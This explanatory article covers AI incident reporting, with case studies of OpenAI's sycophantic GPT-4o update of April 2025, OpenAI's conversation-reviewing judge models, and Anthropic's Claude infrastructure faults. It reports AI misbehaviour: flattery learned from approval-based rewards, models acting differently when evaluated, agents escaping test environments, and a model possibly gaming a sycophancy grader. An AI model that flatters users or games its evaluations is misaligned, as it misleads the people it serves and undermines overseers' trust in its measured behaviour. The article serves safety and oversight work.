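# Building incident reporting into AI deployment: how reports change models and users' trust

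## What it means to build incident reporting into an AI deployment

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of how a system failed in use and passing them to people who can investigate and prevent a repeat. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all have such schemes. In the best known, which dates from 1975, people who work in US aviation send confidential reports of hazards to the space agency NASA, which runs the scheme for the aviation regulator. Incident reporting came later to artificial intelligence (AI), where developers test a system, release it to millions of people, and then depend on those people to learn about many of its failures.

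People who work on policy often use "incident reporting" in a narrower sense. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), reserve the term for a formal notice to a government body. The wider sense, which covers any report from anyone that reaches a person able to change the system, matters more to people trying to repair a model.

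### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or malfunction causes harm or breaks a limit people have set for it, such as when a coding assistant deletes a customer's database. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as when a permission check blocks the assistant's command to delete the database.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that laws and databases define "incident" differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards, counts only events that led to harm, and the EU's AI Act mostly does the same. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harmful events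 and near misses. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) has a separate term, "control incident", for significant uninstructed actions by AI agents that compromise an operator's limits.

A developer has more evidence to work with if it records near misses as well as harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm; another medical estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. The ratio for AI is unknown because there is no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. If the ratio is similar to the one in hospitals, a developer who logs only harm is discarding most of the available warnings.

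### Why tests before release miss failures

A deployment pipeline is the fixed sequence of training, tests, approvals, staged release and monitoring that a model version passes through. The tests come early and cannot find every problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-4, gives several reasons. Testers work in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs. A model usually runs inside a larger product with its own servers and tools, which standard benchmarks do not measure. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

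High request volume makes these problems worse, because a fault too rare to show up in testing can still occur many times a day in use. Suppose a fault appears once in a million requests. A test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of hitting it, since 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01. A service that handles 100 million requests a day will produce it about 100 times daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once before release, testers would need about three million requests, drawn from the same mix that users will send, and they would have to recognise the failure when it occurred.

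### The loop, step by step

A working incident reporting system has ten steps: detection, report, triage, containment, root cause, change, incident-derived test, release gate, notice to users, and a check that the fix held. An invented case illustrates them. A pharmacy chain uses a language model to answer questions in its website's chat window. After an update, the assistant sometimes gives parents the adult dose of a painkiller for a child. The developer had tested children's doses, but every test question stated the child's age in its first line. Parents using the chat mention "my son" and ask about the dose four messages later.

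Detection means that a person or an automated monitor identifies the failure. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers of automated monitoring. Fast classifiers (programs that label text) screen requests and answers as they pass, slower ones recheck flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of the logs look for patterns that the fast checks miss. In this case, a parent notices the failure but none of these layers does, because a sentence giving a painkiller dose looks ordinary.

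Her complaint becomes a useful report only if the developer also receives the conversation, the time, the model version, and some record of what had recently changed and who approved it. This is hard because chat logs contain personal data, and a developer's privacy commitments to business customers can prevent the logs from being shared.

Triage means sorting incoming reports by severity and deciding who investigates each one and how fast. Three reports of wrong doses for children should go ahead of three thousand complaints about tone. Containment comes next, before anyone understands the cause. The developer can block all answers about doses or roll back the released version to an earlier one. Agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, are harder to contain. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a trade-press account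 of a NIST workshop, isolating one machine may not be enough because an agent may have access to many connected services; responders may also need to revoke its credentials.

The root cause of an incident is the fault without which it would not have happened. In the pharmacy case, the wrong dose was the first visible sign. The root cause was that an engineer, while shortening the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), had cut the line telling the model to establish the patient's age. Finding such a fault takes patience when the same conversation goes well nine times out of ten, and ExecutiveGov lists the difficulty of reproducing AI incidents among the workshop's findings. It also takes access to information about the system, such as its training data. Rao and colleagues recount an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective, and the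 team without access to the training data failed.

The developer then makes a change, here by restoring the missing line, and writes an incident-derived test. This is an evaluation built from the real failure and run on later versions to check whether the failure returns. Because outputs vary, one passing run is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If the fault appeared in 2% of conversations, a version that still has it will pass 50 runs in a row about 36% of the time (0.98^50). It takes 149 runs to bring that risk below 5%.

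A release gate is a condition that a version must meet before it is released or restarted. The test derived from the incident should be part of this gate, so that a version that fails it is blocked. The developer should then tell users which answers were wrong, between which dates, and what it has changed. A parent who was told a wrong dose needs this notice sooner than the public does.

Finally, somebody checks that the fix held in real use by comparing the rate of incidents before and after it, because a raw count can fall just because people used the system less. If wrong doses drop from ten last week to five this week, but parents also asked half as many questions, the rate hasn't changed. The rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of use, called the denominator, which here is the number of questions.

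### Where a change can go

"Fix the model" can refer to work in quite different places:

- Model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Retraining can remove a bad tendency at its source, but it is slow and can disturb behaviour that was fine before.
- The system prompt. An edit takes minutes. So does a harmful edit, as the pharmacy found.
- Filters that block certain requests or answers. The model's tendency remains, and a rephrased question may get past.
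- Tools and permissions: which files, networks or payment systems an agent can reach. A permission that the operator has withdrawn gives protection even if the model goes on misbehaving.
- Serving software, which runs the model on the company's servers and routes requests to it. A bug here can spoil answers while the weights stay exactly as they were.
- The release process itself, meaning the tests, the approvals and the question of who can say no.

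The last of these is easy to forget. Restoring one line repairs the pharmacy's prompt, but engineers can still change the prompt without rerunning the dose tests. Unless the developer also requires those tests after each change, the next shortened prompt may be missing some other important line.

### Who reports

Reports come from users, automated monitors, staff and outsiders. Only users see the system in real work, but they are an unreliable source of reports. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Users also tend to complain to the business they deal with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a product problem had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. Similarly, a complaint about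 an AI system may reach the pharmacy that uses it but not the developer.

Monitors can handle volumes that no human team could read, but they miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. The human share could well be higher for fluent but wrong answers than for these service faults.

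Staff often know about a problem early but have reasons to keep quiet. According to Wei and Heim, fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason individuals do not report. The US aviation scheme addresses this fear by removing names and, with certain exceptions, not using the reports for enforcement. Reports can also come from outsiders, including researchers, journalists, government evaluators and companies that an AI system has damaged. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that when AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026, the public learned of it from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

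### The state of monitoring after release

AI 800-4 is the most systematic official attempt to establish how much of this loop exists in practice. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether the system still works, whether its infrastructure stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is attacked or misused, whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has on society.

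The gaps they list are basic ones. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring, and organisations have few incentives to report incidents. How people interact with a system drew a wider range of complaints than other kinds of monitoring, among them that too little research covers the feedback between users and the system. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". All this is a collection of expert opinion, with no audit of companies behind it, and the workshops predate the incidents of 2026. Still, the gaps do not seem to have closed. In a bulletin of November 2026 about a later workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency still lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility as future work. ("SI" is for "super intelligence", the US government's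 term for such systems.)

### Bolted on or built in

Incident reporting is built into an AI deployment when a report can stop a release and every confirmed report must lead to a recorded change, so that people can later look up what the developer altered and which test now checks for a repeat. Reporting has only been added on when the developer has no plan for handling anomalies. Users get a form and perhaps an acknowledgement, but nobody who reads the reports can delay a release, and the next version ships on schedule.

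Wei and Heim describe two incident reporting schemes run by NASA. The US aviation scheme has received more than two million reports and regularly sends hazard warnings back to the industry. The railway regulator copied it, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought the scheme ineffective. The comparison cannot isolate a cause, since aviation also had years of cooperation between regulator and industry. But it suggests that a good form and a neutral recipient are not enough, and that people stop reporting when they see nothing come of it.

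Building incident reporting into a deployment carries risks. If any report can stop a release, a mistaken or malicious one can too, and the delay also holds back any repairs in that release. A duty to change something in response to reports may also lead to hasty changes. Triage can address most of these risks. Whether a report can stop a release should depend on its confirmed severity, and an unconfirmed report can be closed with a written reason for taking no action.

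Air traffic control is an example of an AI deployment with incident reporting built in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate a framework for human oversight. AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of collisions and recommend routes. Controllers can accept a recommendation, alter it, override it or switch the function off and work by hand. Supervisors report incidents to the design, management, safety and legal teams, who notify regulators where necessary. The design teams manage the incident logs, which also include errors that led to no incident, and engineers can replay events to trace a bad prediction. A change to the system often needs several weeks of simulation without an incident before controllers use it. Controllers are also told when procedures change.

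Gaube and colleagues produced this description by filling in a template, without observing a control room, so it shows the arrangement as designed. Control rooms also have strict certification and a small number of highly trained users, whereas a chatbot has frequent new versions and millions of users its developer doesn't know. Requiring several weeks without incidents before each new version would be a heavy burden, but developers can still use the incident log to decide whether to release one.

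### Trust calibration

The reporting loop repairs the system and also changes what users believe about it. Trust calibration is the match between how reliable people think a system is on each task and how reliable it actually is. In the standard source, the 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See credit the idea to earlier work by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine, so experiments also measure what people do with a system's answers. Too much trust makes people more likely to accept wrong outputs (overreliance), and too little makes them more likely to reject correct ones (underreliance).

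Suppose a user expects 95% accuracy from an assistant that is right 80% of the time when it reads contracts and 97% of the time when it translates letters. In 100 contract questions she expects 5 errors and gets 20, so she will probably check too little. In 100 translations she expects 5 errors and gets 3, so she may check slightly too much. If she uses the assistant equally for both tasks, its average accuracy is 88.5%. Publishing only that average, though it is accurate, could worsen her calibration on translations. If she adopted it, she would underestimate the assistant's accuracy on translations by 8.5 points instead of 2, and she would still overestimate its accuracy on contracts by 8.5 points.

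She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which trust distinguishes between a system's separate functions. They also describe temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows changes in capability over time. Suppose an update raises the contract figure from 80% to 92%. A user who had a bad experience in the spring and still rechecks every clause could now check less, but she can't know that unless the developer tells her which task improved.

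## The ChatGPT update that flattered users, April 2025

In April 2025 the AI company OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and four days later began to withdraw the update because it flattered users. The new version praised poor ideas, confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means putting a user's approval ahead of the truth. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The update was an incident even in conversations where it harmed nobody, because it broke a limit OpenAI had set.

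Users' ratings helped to make the model flatter them, but their complaints later led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April 2025, and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first post "relatively thin" and later likened the second to a good report on a service outage.

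The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the misbehaviour. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

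Users had started complaining publicly at once. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

OpenAI had received earlier warnings, though they did not look like complaints. In March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. The senders were describing a failure but thought ChatGPT was working well, so a form that asked "What went wrong?" would have collected none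 of their messages. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's own investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress either. They were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

### How a rating becomes a reward

To train a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from large amounts of text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

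The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and as a report it can lead someone to read the conversation and decide whether the user was right. Using the same click as a reward changes the model without this review, so a user who dislikes a correct answer trains the model away from it.

Even a small weight on user approval can be enough to favor flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user asks about the cereal café and the model drafts two answers. The honest answer explains why the café would probably lose money. The flattering one gives nearly the same advice but opens by calling the idea brilliant. Each answer gets a quality score (Q) from a grader and an approval score (A) from users' ratings. The total reward is R = (1 − w)Q + wA, where w is the weight on approval.

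| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (Q) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Approval (A) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Reward with no weight on approval | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Reward with 5% weight on approval | 0.780 | 0.767 |
| Reward with 10% weight on approval | 0.760 | 0.774 |

The flattering answer ranks higher once w passes about 7.4% (0.04 ÷ 0.54). Its lead at 10% is tiny, but reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over many prompts and pushes the model in the same direction each time, so the model can learn to flatter habitually.

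The table also helps to explain why nobody foresaw the problem. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI had tested them separately, and each looked beneficial alone. Suppose two of them each add a signal with a 5% weight that favours agreeable answers. Either signal alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer in front. OpenAI has not published the real weights, but its early assessment was similar. It said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler diagnosis, in which teams at the company traced the fault to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

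People reward flattery partly because they want more than accuracy from chatbots. Fortune (2025) describes research in which people say they also want them to be friendly and helpful. Stronger evidence comes from a study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, which The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* summarises. The researchers tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

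The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Even one sycophantic conversation made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, yet participants still preferred the sycophantic models. The person who loses out may be a friend or partner who never sees the chat and has no way to report it.

Timing makes this worse because users rate an answer seconds after reading it, long before they can see how its advice turns out. In its first post, OpenAI said its mistake was focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

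### Why the tests passed

OpenAI put each new version through four kinds of check before release. Offline evaluations scored the model's answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In "vibe checks", experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new version so the company could compare their reactions with everyone else's.

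The offline evaluations that OpenAI ran before release generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work was not yet part of the deployment process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The A/B test also looked good, but its result was more misleading. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers and how much people used the product. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the version known internally as HH had won because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the training had just rewarded the model for pleasing users, so measuring whether users were pleased could not show that the training had gone too far. A more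 sycophantic model would probably have scored even better, and testing with more users would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

That left the staff who had talked to the model, and the two accounts differ on whether they had identified sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a channel in the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If OpenAI is right, the company mainly lacked a test. But adding one would not be enough if the employees are right, because staff had named the problem beforehand but lacked the power to stop the release.

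OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite the doubts of a few experts. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI had a reporting channel, but no release gate through which those reports could block a launch.

### A rollback to a version that also flattered

OpenAI told users on 29 April that they were back on an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. The restored version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, was more balanced than HH but had problems of its own. Altman wrote after the episode that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

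How much a rollback helps depends on how much better the older version is. OpenAI could reverse HH within a day because it was new and had added little that anyone would miss. The longer a fault stays in a product, the more later improvements a rollback would also remove.

The official notice was a poor guide for users who wanted to know how far to trust ChatGPT's praise. Someone who read only that OpenAI had removed the flattering update could reasonably conclude that the praise was now trustworthy. In neither post did OpenAI report how sycophantic the restored version was, or how much users relied on the model before and after the rollback. It did admit that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the update to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little about the changes.

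The consequences of the longer period are harder to establish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters describe sycophantic behaviour through the spring and summer, so the few days of HH cannot account for all the cases. A crisis during a conversation also does not prove that the chatbot caused it. By October 2026 people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

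### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's two posts contain a long list of intended changes. The main ones were to:

- treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the checks before release;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
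- let volunteers try some versions early, in what it called an "alpha" phase;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more of the behaviour that the Model Spec describes;
- count long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback;
- let users choose between several default personalities;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy evaluation is the easiest of these to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, reports sycophancy scores, where lower is better. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. A slower version that reasons before it answers scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

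OpenAI reported large percentage reductions without publishing the starting rates. If 10% of GPT-4o's answers to free users were sycophantic, a fall of 69% leaves 3.1%; if 1% were, it leaves 0.31%. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not with HH, so these scores do not show how bad the April update was. OpenAI called the figures from real traffic preliminary.

Besides adding a test, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. OpenAI notes in the system card that changes in training have a stronger effect than changes to the system prompt, so this was a deeper repair than the prompt change made on the Sunday night in April. However, a model trained to satisfy a sycophancy grader may learn to avoid the obvious compliments that the grader catches and keep subtler forms of agreement. OpenAI does not state whether the grader used for the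 published scores was independent of the one used in training. If it was not, some of the improvement may only show that the model learned to pass that grader.

Outside evidence supports some improvement in later models. Digital Trends describes a study by researchers from City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. In tests by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

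Users disagree about how much has changed. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist ran five small tests in 2026. In one, the journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then said in a fresh conversation that it had made them lonelier, and asked each time whether ChatGPT agreed. It agreed with "part of" the first claim and "broadly" with the second, which the journalist judged to be slight validation. One pair of answers proves little, and ChatGPT may have agreed more with the second claim only because it is more plausible, but a developer could run the same comparison on thousands of opposed opinions.

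OpenAI's later system cards focus less on flattery itself and more on its most serious effects. In an addendum of October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the share of answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The addendum also introduced new sets of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August 2026 update of ChatGPT, has no separate section on sycophancy, but it includes tests of mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance in which a simulated user talks to the model at length and the conversation changes with the model's answers. These tests cover some of the worst results of sycophancy, but a model could pass them and still flatter users about things like their business plans.

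It is harder to establish whether a bad result now blocks a release, partly because companies rarely publish the versions they reject. One clue comes from the August 2026 update, in which 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in the simulated conversations about self-harm complied with policy, against 96.7% for the version it replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant but released the model because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers. It promised to keep monitoring the model after launch and to investigate why the two tests gave different results.

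In April 2025, too, OpenAI let a good result from live users outweigh a warning from another source. The two decisions differ, because the 2026 live test counted bad answers, while the 2025 test mostly showed how much people liked the new version. The 2026 offline test was also deliberately difficult, so its error rates do not describe ordinary use. And OpenAI published the decline, whereas in 2025 it told users too little about what the update changed. But OpenAI had promised to block launches on imperfect evidence even when the A/B test looks good, and a significant decline in a self-harm test is better evidence than a tester's feeling that something is off.

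Digital Trends reports that, according to OpenAI, newer models complied with policy in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. The 99% figure is well above the 90.1% in the August card, so the two probably come from different tests or versions, and neither shows the rate in real use.

OpenAI's promise of a choice of personalities is easier to confirm, since by November 2025 users could pick one, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". By then many users had complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI had made it sound friendlier in response, The Decoder reported. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. So user complaints led OpenAI to withdraw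 a sycophantic model in April and to make the next model warmer in August. A developer that simply did what most complaining users wanted would have reversed direction in the same way. Someone has to judge whether a complaint describes a fault, using a standard other than user satisfaction.

### Searching conversations for failures

One way to apply such a standard is to treat users' reactions as clues and then examine what the model did. Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI does this in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, using the term "judges" for the AI models that do the reading.

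The judges review past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They are not told which kinds of failure to expect. They first look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, quote the evidence and describe the effect on the user. Finally, they group similar findings, so that many separate complaints can reveal one pattern.

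This finds problems that a rating button would miss or leave unexplained. In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro, a small program, to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT's macro deleted entire rows with no confirmation step or backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and reacted with dismay. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether it should do the obvious next step. Each question was harmless, and the fault was visible only across the whole conversation. In a third, a user asked about an earthquake they had just felt, and ChatGPT kept insisting on details of a different earthquake from outdated sources.

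Sheahan's main result is that conversations in which mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. This makes mood a useful but weak clue. Sheahan gives neither the number of conversations behind the result nor the underlying rate of violations, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, against 1% of the rest. A reviewer who reads only the conversations with worsening mood would find violations about 1.8 times as fast as one who reads at random (2% of conversations against 1.1%), but would miss 900 of the 1,100 conversations with violations.

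The judges can also be wrong, so Sheahan tested them separately. The test set combined real conversations with ones in which people had deliberately provoked bad behaviour, so it contained more problems than ordinary traffic does. Each judge scored the severity of every issue from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe), and she compared these scores with human experts' labels. She also calculated each judge's F1 score, a standard measure that combines how many real problems it found with how many false alarms it raised. GPT-5 did best on both severity and F1, followed by two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and then o1. Giving a judge more time to reason also helped, but less. Severity scores that agree with experts are useful for triage because they could put a deleted spreadsheet ahead of eight annoying questions.

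As a further check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversation text alone. They found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o and less prone to untrue statements, which matches what users had said publicly. This shows that the judges can detect real differences between models, but it is weaker evidence that they find problems nobody knew about, because these differences were already known.

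OpenAI was evaluating its own product. It wrote the rules, trained the model under examination, built the judges and chose what to publish. GPT-5 judged answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-5, so it may miss the same problems as the model it is judging. The study also excludes people who opt out of data sharing, who may use ChatGPT for different things. An outside group with access to a sample of the conversations could compare the judges' verdicts with those of its own experts. Sheahan suggests that the findings could reveal gaps in the Model Spec and guide safety work, but she names no model change that resulted from them, so the study covers the early steps of the reporting loop but not the repair.

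Sheahan says explicitly that mood only directs the search and is not a training target. The April update shows why this matters. Suppose ChatGPT correctly tells someone that their café will lose money, and they become upset. In a search, a judge reads the conversation, finds no violation and moves on, and only a little computing time is wasted. If mood were a reward, the same conversation would teach the model to be less honest with the next person. Mood would also become less useful for finding failures, because a model that had learned to keep people cheerful would leave the judges fewer signs of them in users' replies.

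By then, OpenAI had also found a safer use for explicit complaints. The August 2026 card includes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant. The complaints serve only to identify difficult questions. A grader with web access decides whether the new answers are correct, so the users' annoyance doesn't affect the score.

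A user's mood can fail to reveal sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery do not get upset, at least not until they act on it. A search like Sheahan's would therefore probably have missed many of the conversations that HH spoiled, along with the emails Altman received from delighted people in March. Finding those requires examining the answers that contented users received too.

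## The Claude quality faults that users noticed first

The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw its update in April 2025 were easy to combine because nearly all described the same flattery. That August, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain that its answers had got worse, but they described different problems. Some found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English sentences, some got code with obvious errors, and many other users noticed nothing wrong. Anthropic's engineering report of 17 September, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), attributed the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run Claude.

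### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers reach it through Anthropic's service or the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so a change can make answers worse on one kind without affecting the others.

The first fault began on 5 August in the software that chooses a server for each request. It mistakenly sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long conversations, and those requests got worse answers. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how the system spreads its load, and the share began to rise, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Engineers released a fix on 4 September, but it did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until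 16 September.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced the second fault, a wrong setting on the servers with Google chips. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and picking one at random from the likely ones. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which caused the Thai characters and the broken code. It affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

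The third fault was the hardest to find. In December 2024 Anthropic had discovered that its software for Google chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and ranked the tokens differently. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they released what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug it had been hiding. This bug made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

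Engineers rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Users then reported signs of the same problem in Opus 3, so engineers rolled the code back there on 12 September. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they had failed to reproduce the fault in that model. Anthropic then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

### Why the reports were slow to help

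Anthropic received complaints from early August but did not open an investigation until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Until then, it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests but a much larger share of users. If each request has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of having at least one go there (1 − 0.992^50). About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages also tended to return to the same server, so one programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same tool got none, and each would doubt the other's account.

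Anthropic's regular tests did not detect the drop. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, Claude normally solves 70% of them, and chance moves the score by about two points between runs. If 0.8% of the tasks go to the wrong server, where Claude solves only 60%, the expected score falls by 0.08 points. Even at 16%, the share in the worst hour, it falls by only 1.6 points. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still pass a task after a bad step.

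Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the load change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. The change looked routine, and staff had no clear way to match reports with recent changes. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to reflect a random decline.

### Privacy and diagnosis

Anthropic's controls limit how and when staff can see users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not freely read the ones that had gone wrong. Users who pressed the thumbs-down button or used Claude Code's bug-report command gave engineers more information than those who complained on social media, who often described a problem without providing anything to reproduce.

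Loosening the controls would have made diagnosis easier, but it would have meant less privacy for everyone who shares medical letters or company code with Claude. Relying on volunteered conversations also has a drawback, because the people who submit them may not be typical of those affected.

Engineers can find some faults without reading users' conversations. To find the routing fault, they would probably have needed to know only which server had answered each complainant and how long the conversation was. The token fault, however, required a prompt that would reproduce it. Anthropic promised tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing privacy, but did not explain how they would work. It would be sensible to check technical records first and ask a user for the text only if the records don't identify the fault.

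### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, where the routing fault had occurred. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, a clear example of a test derived from an incident. It mainly asked users to keep sending feedback through the existing buttons and commands, and invited researchers and developers to submit their own ways of testing Claude.

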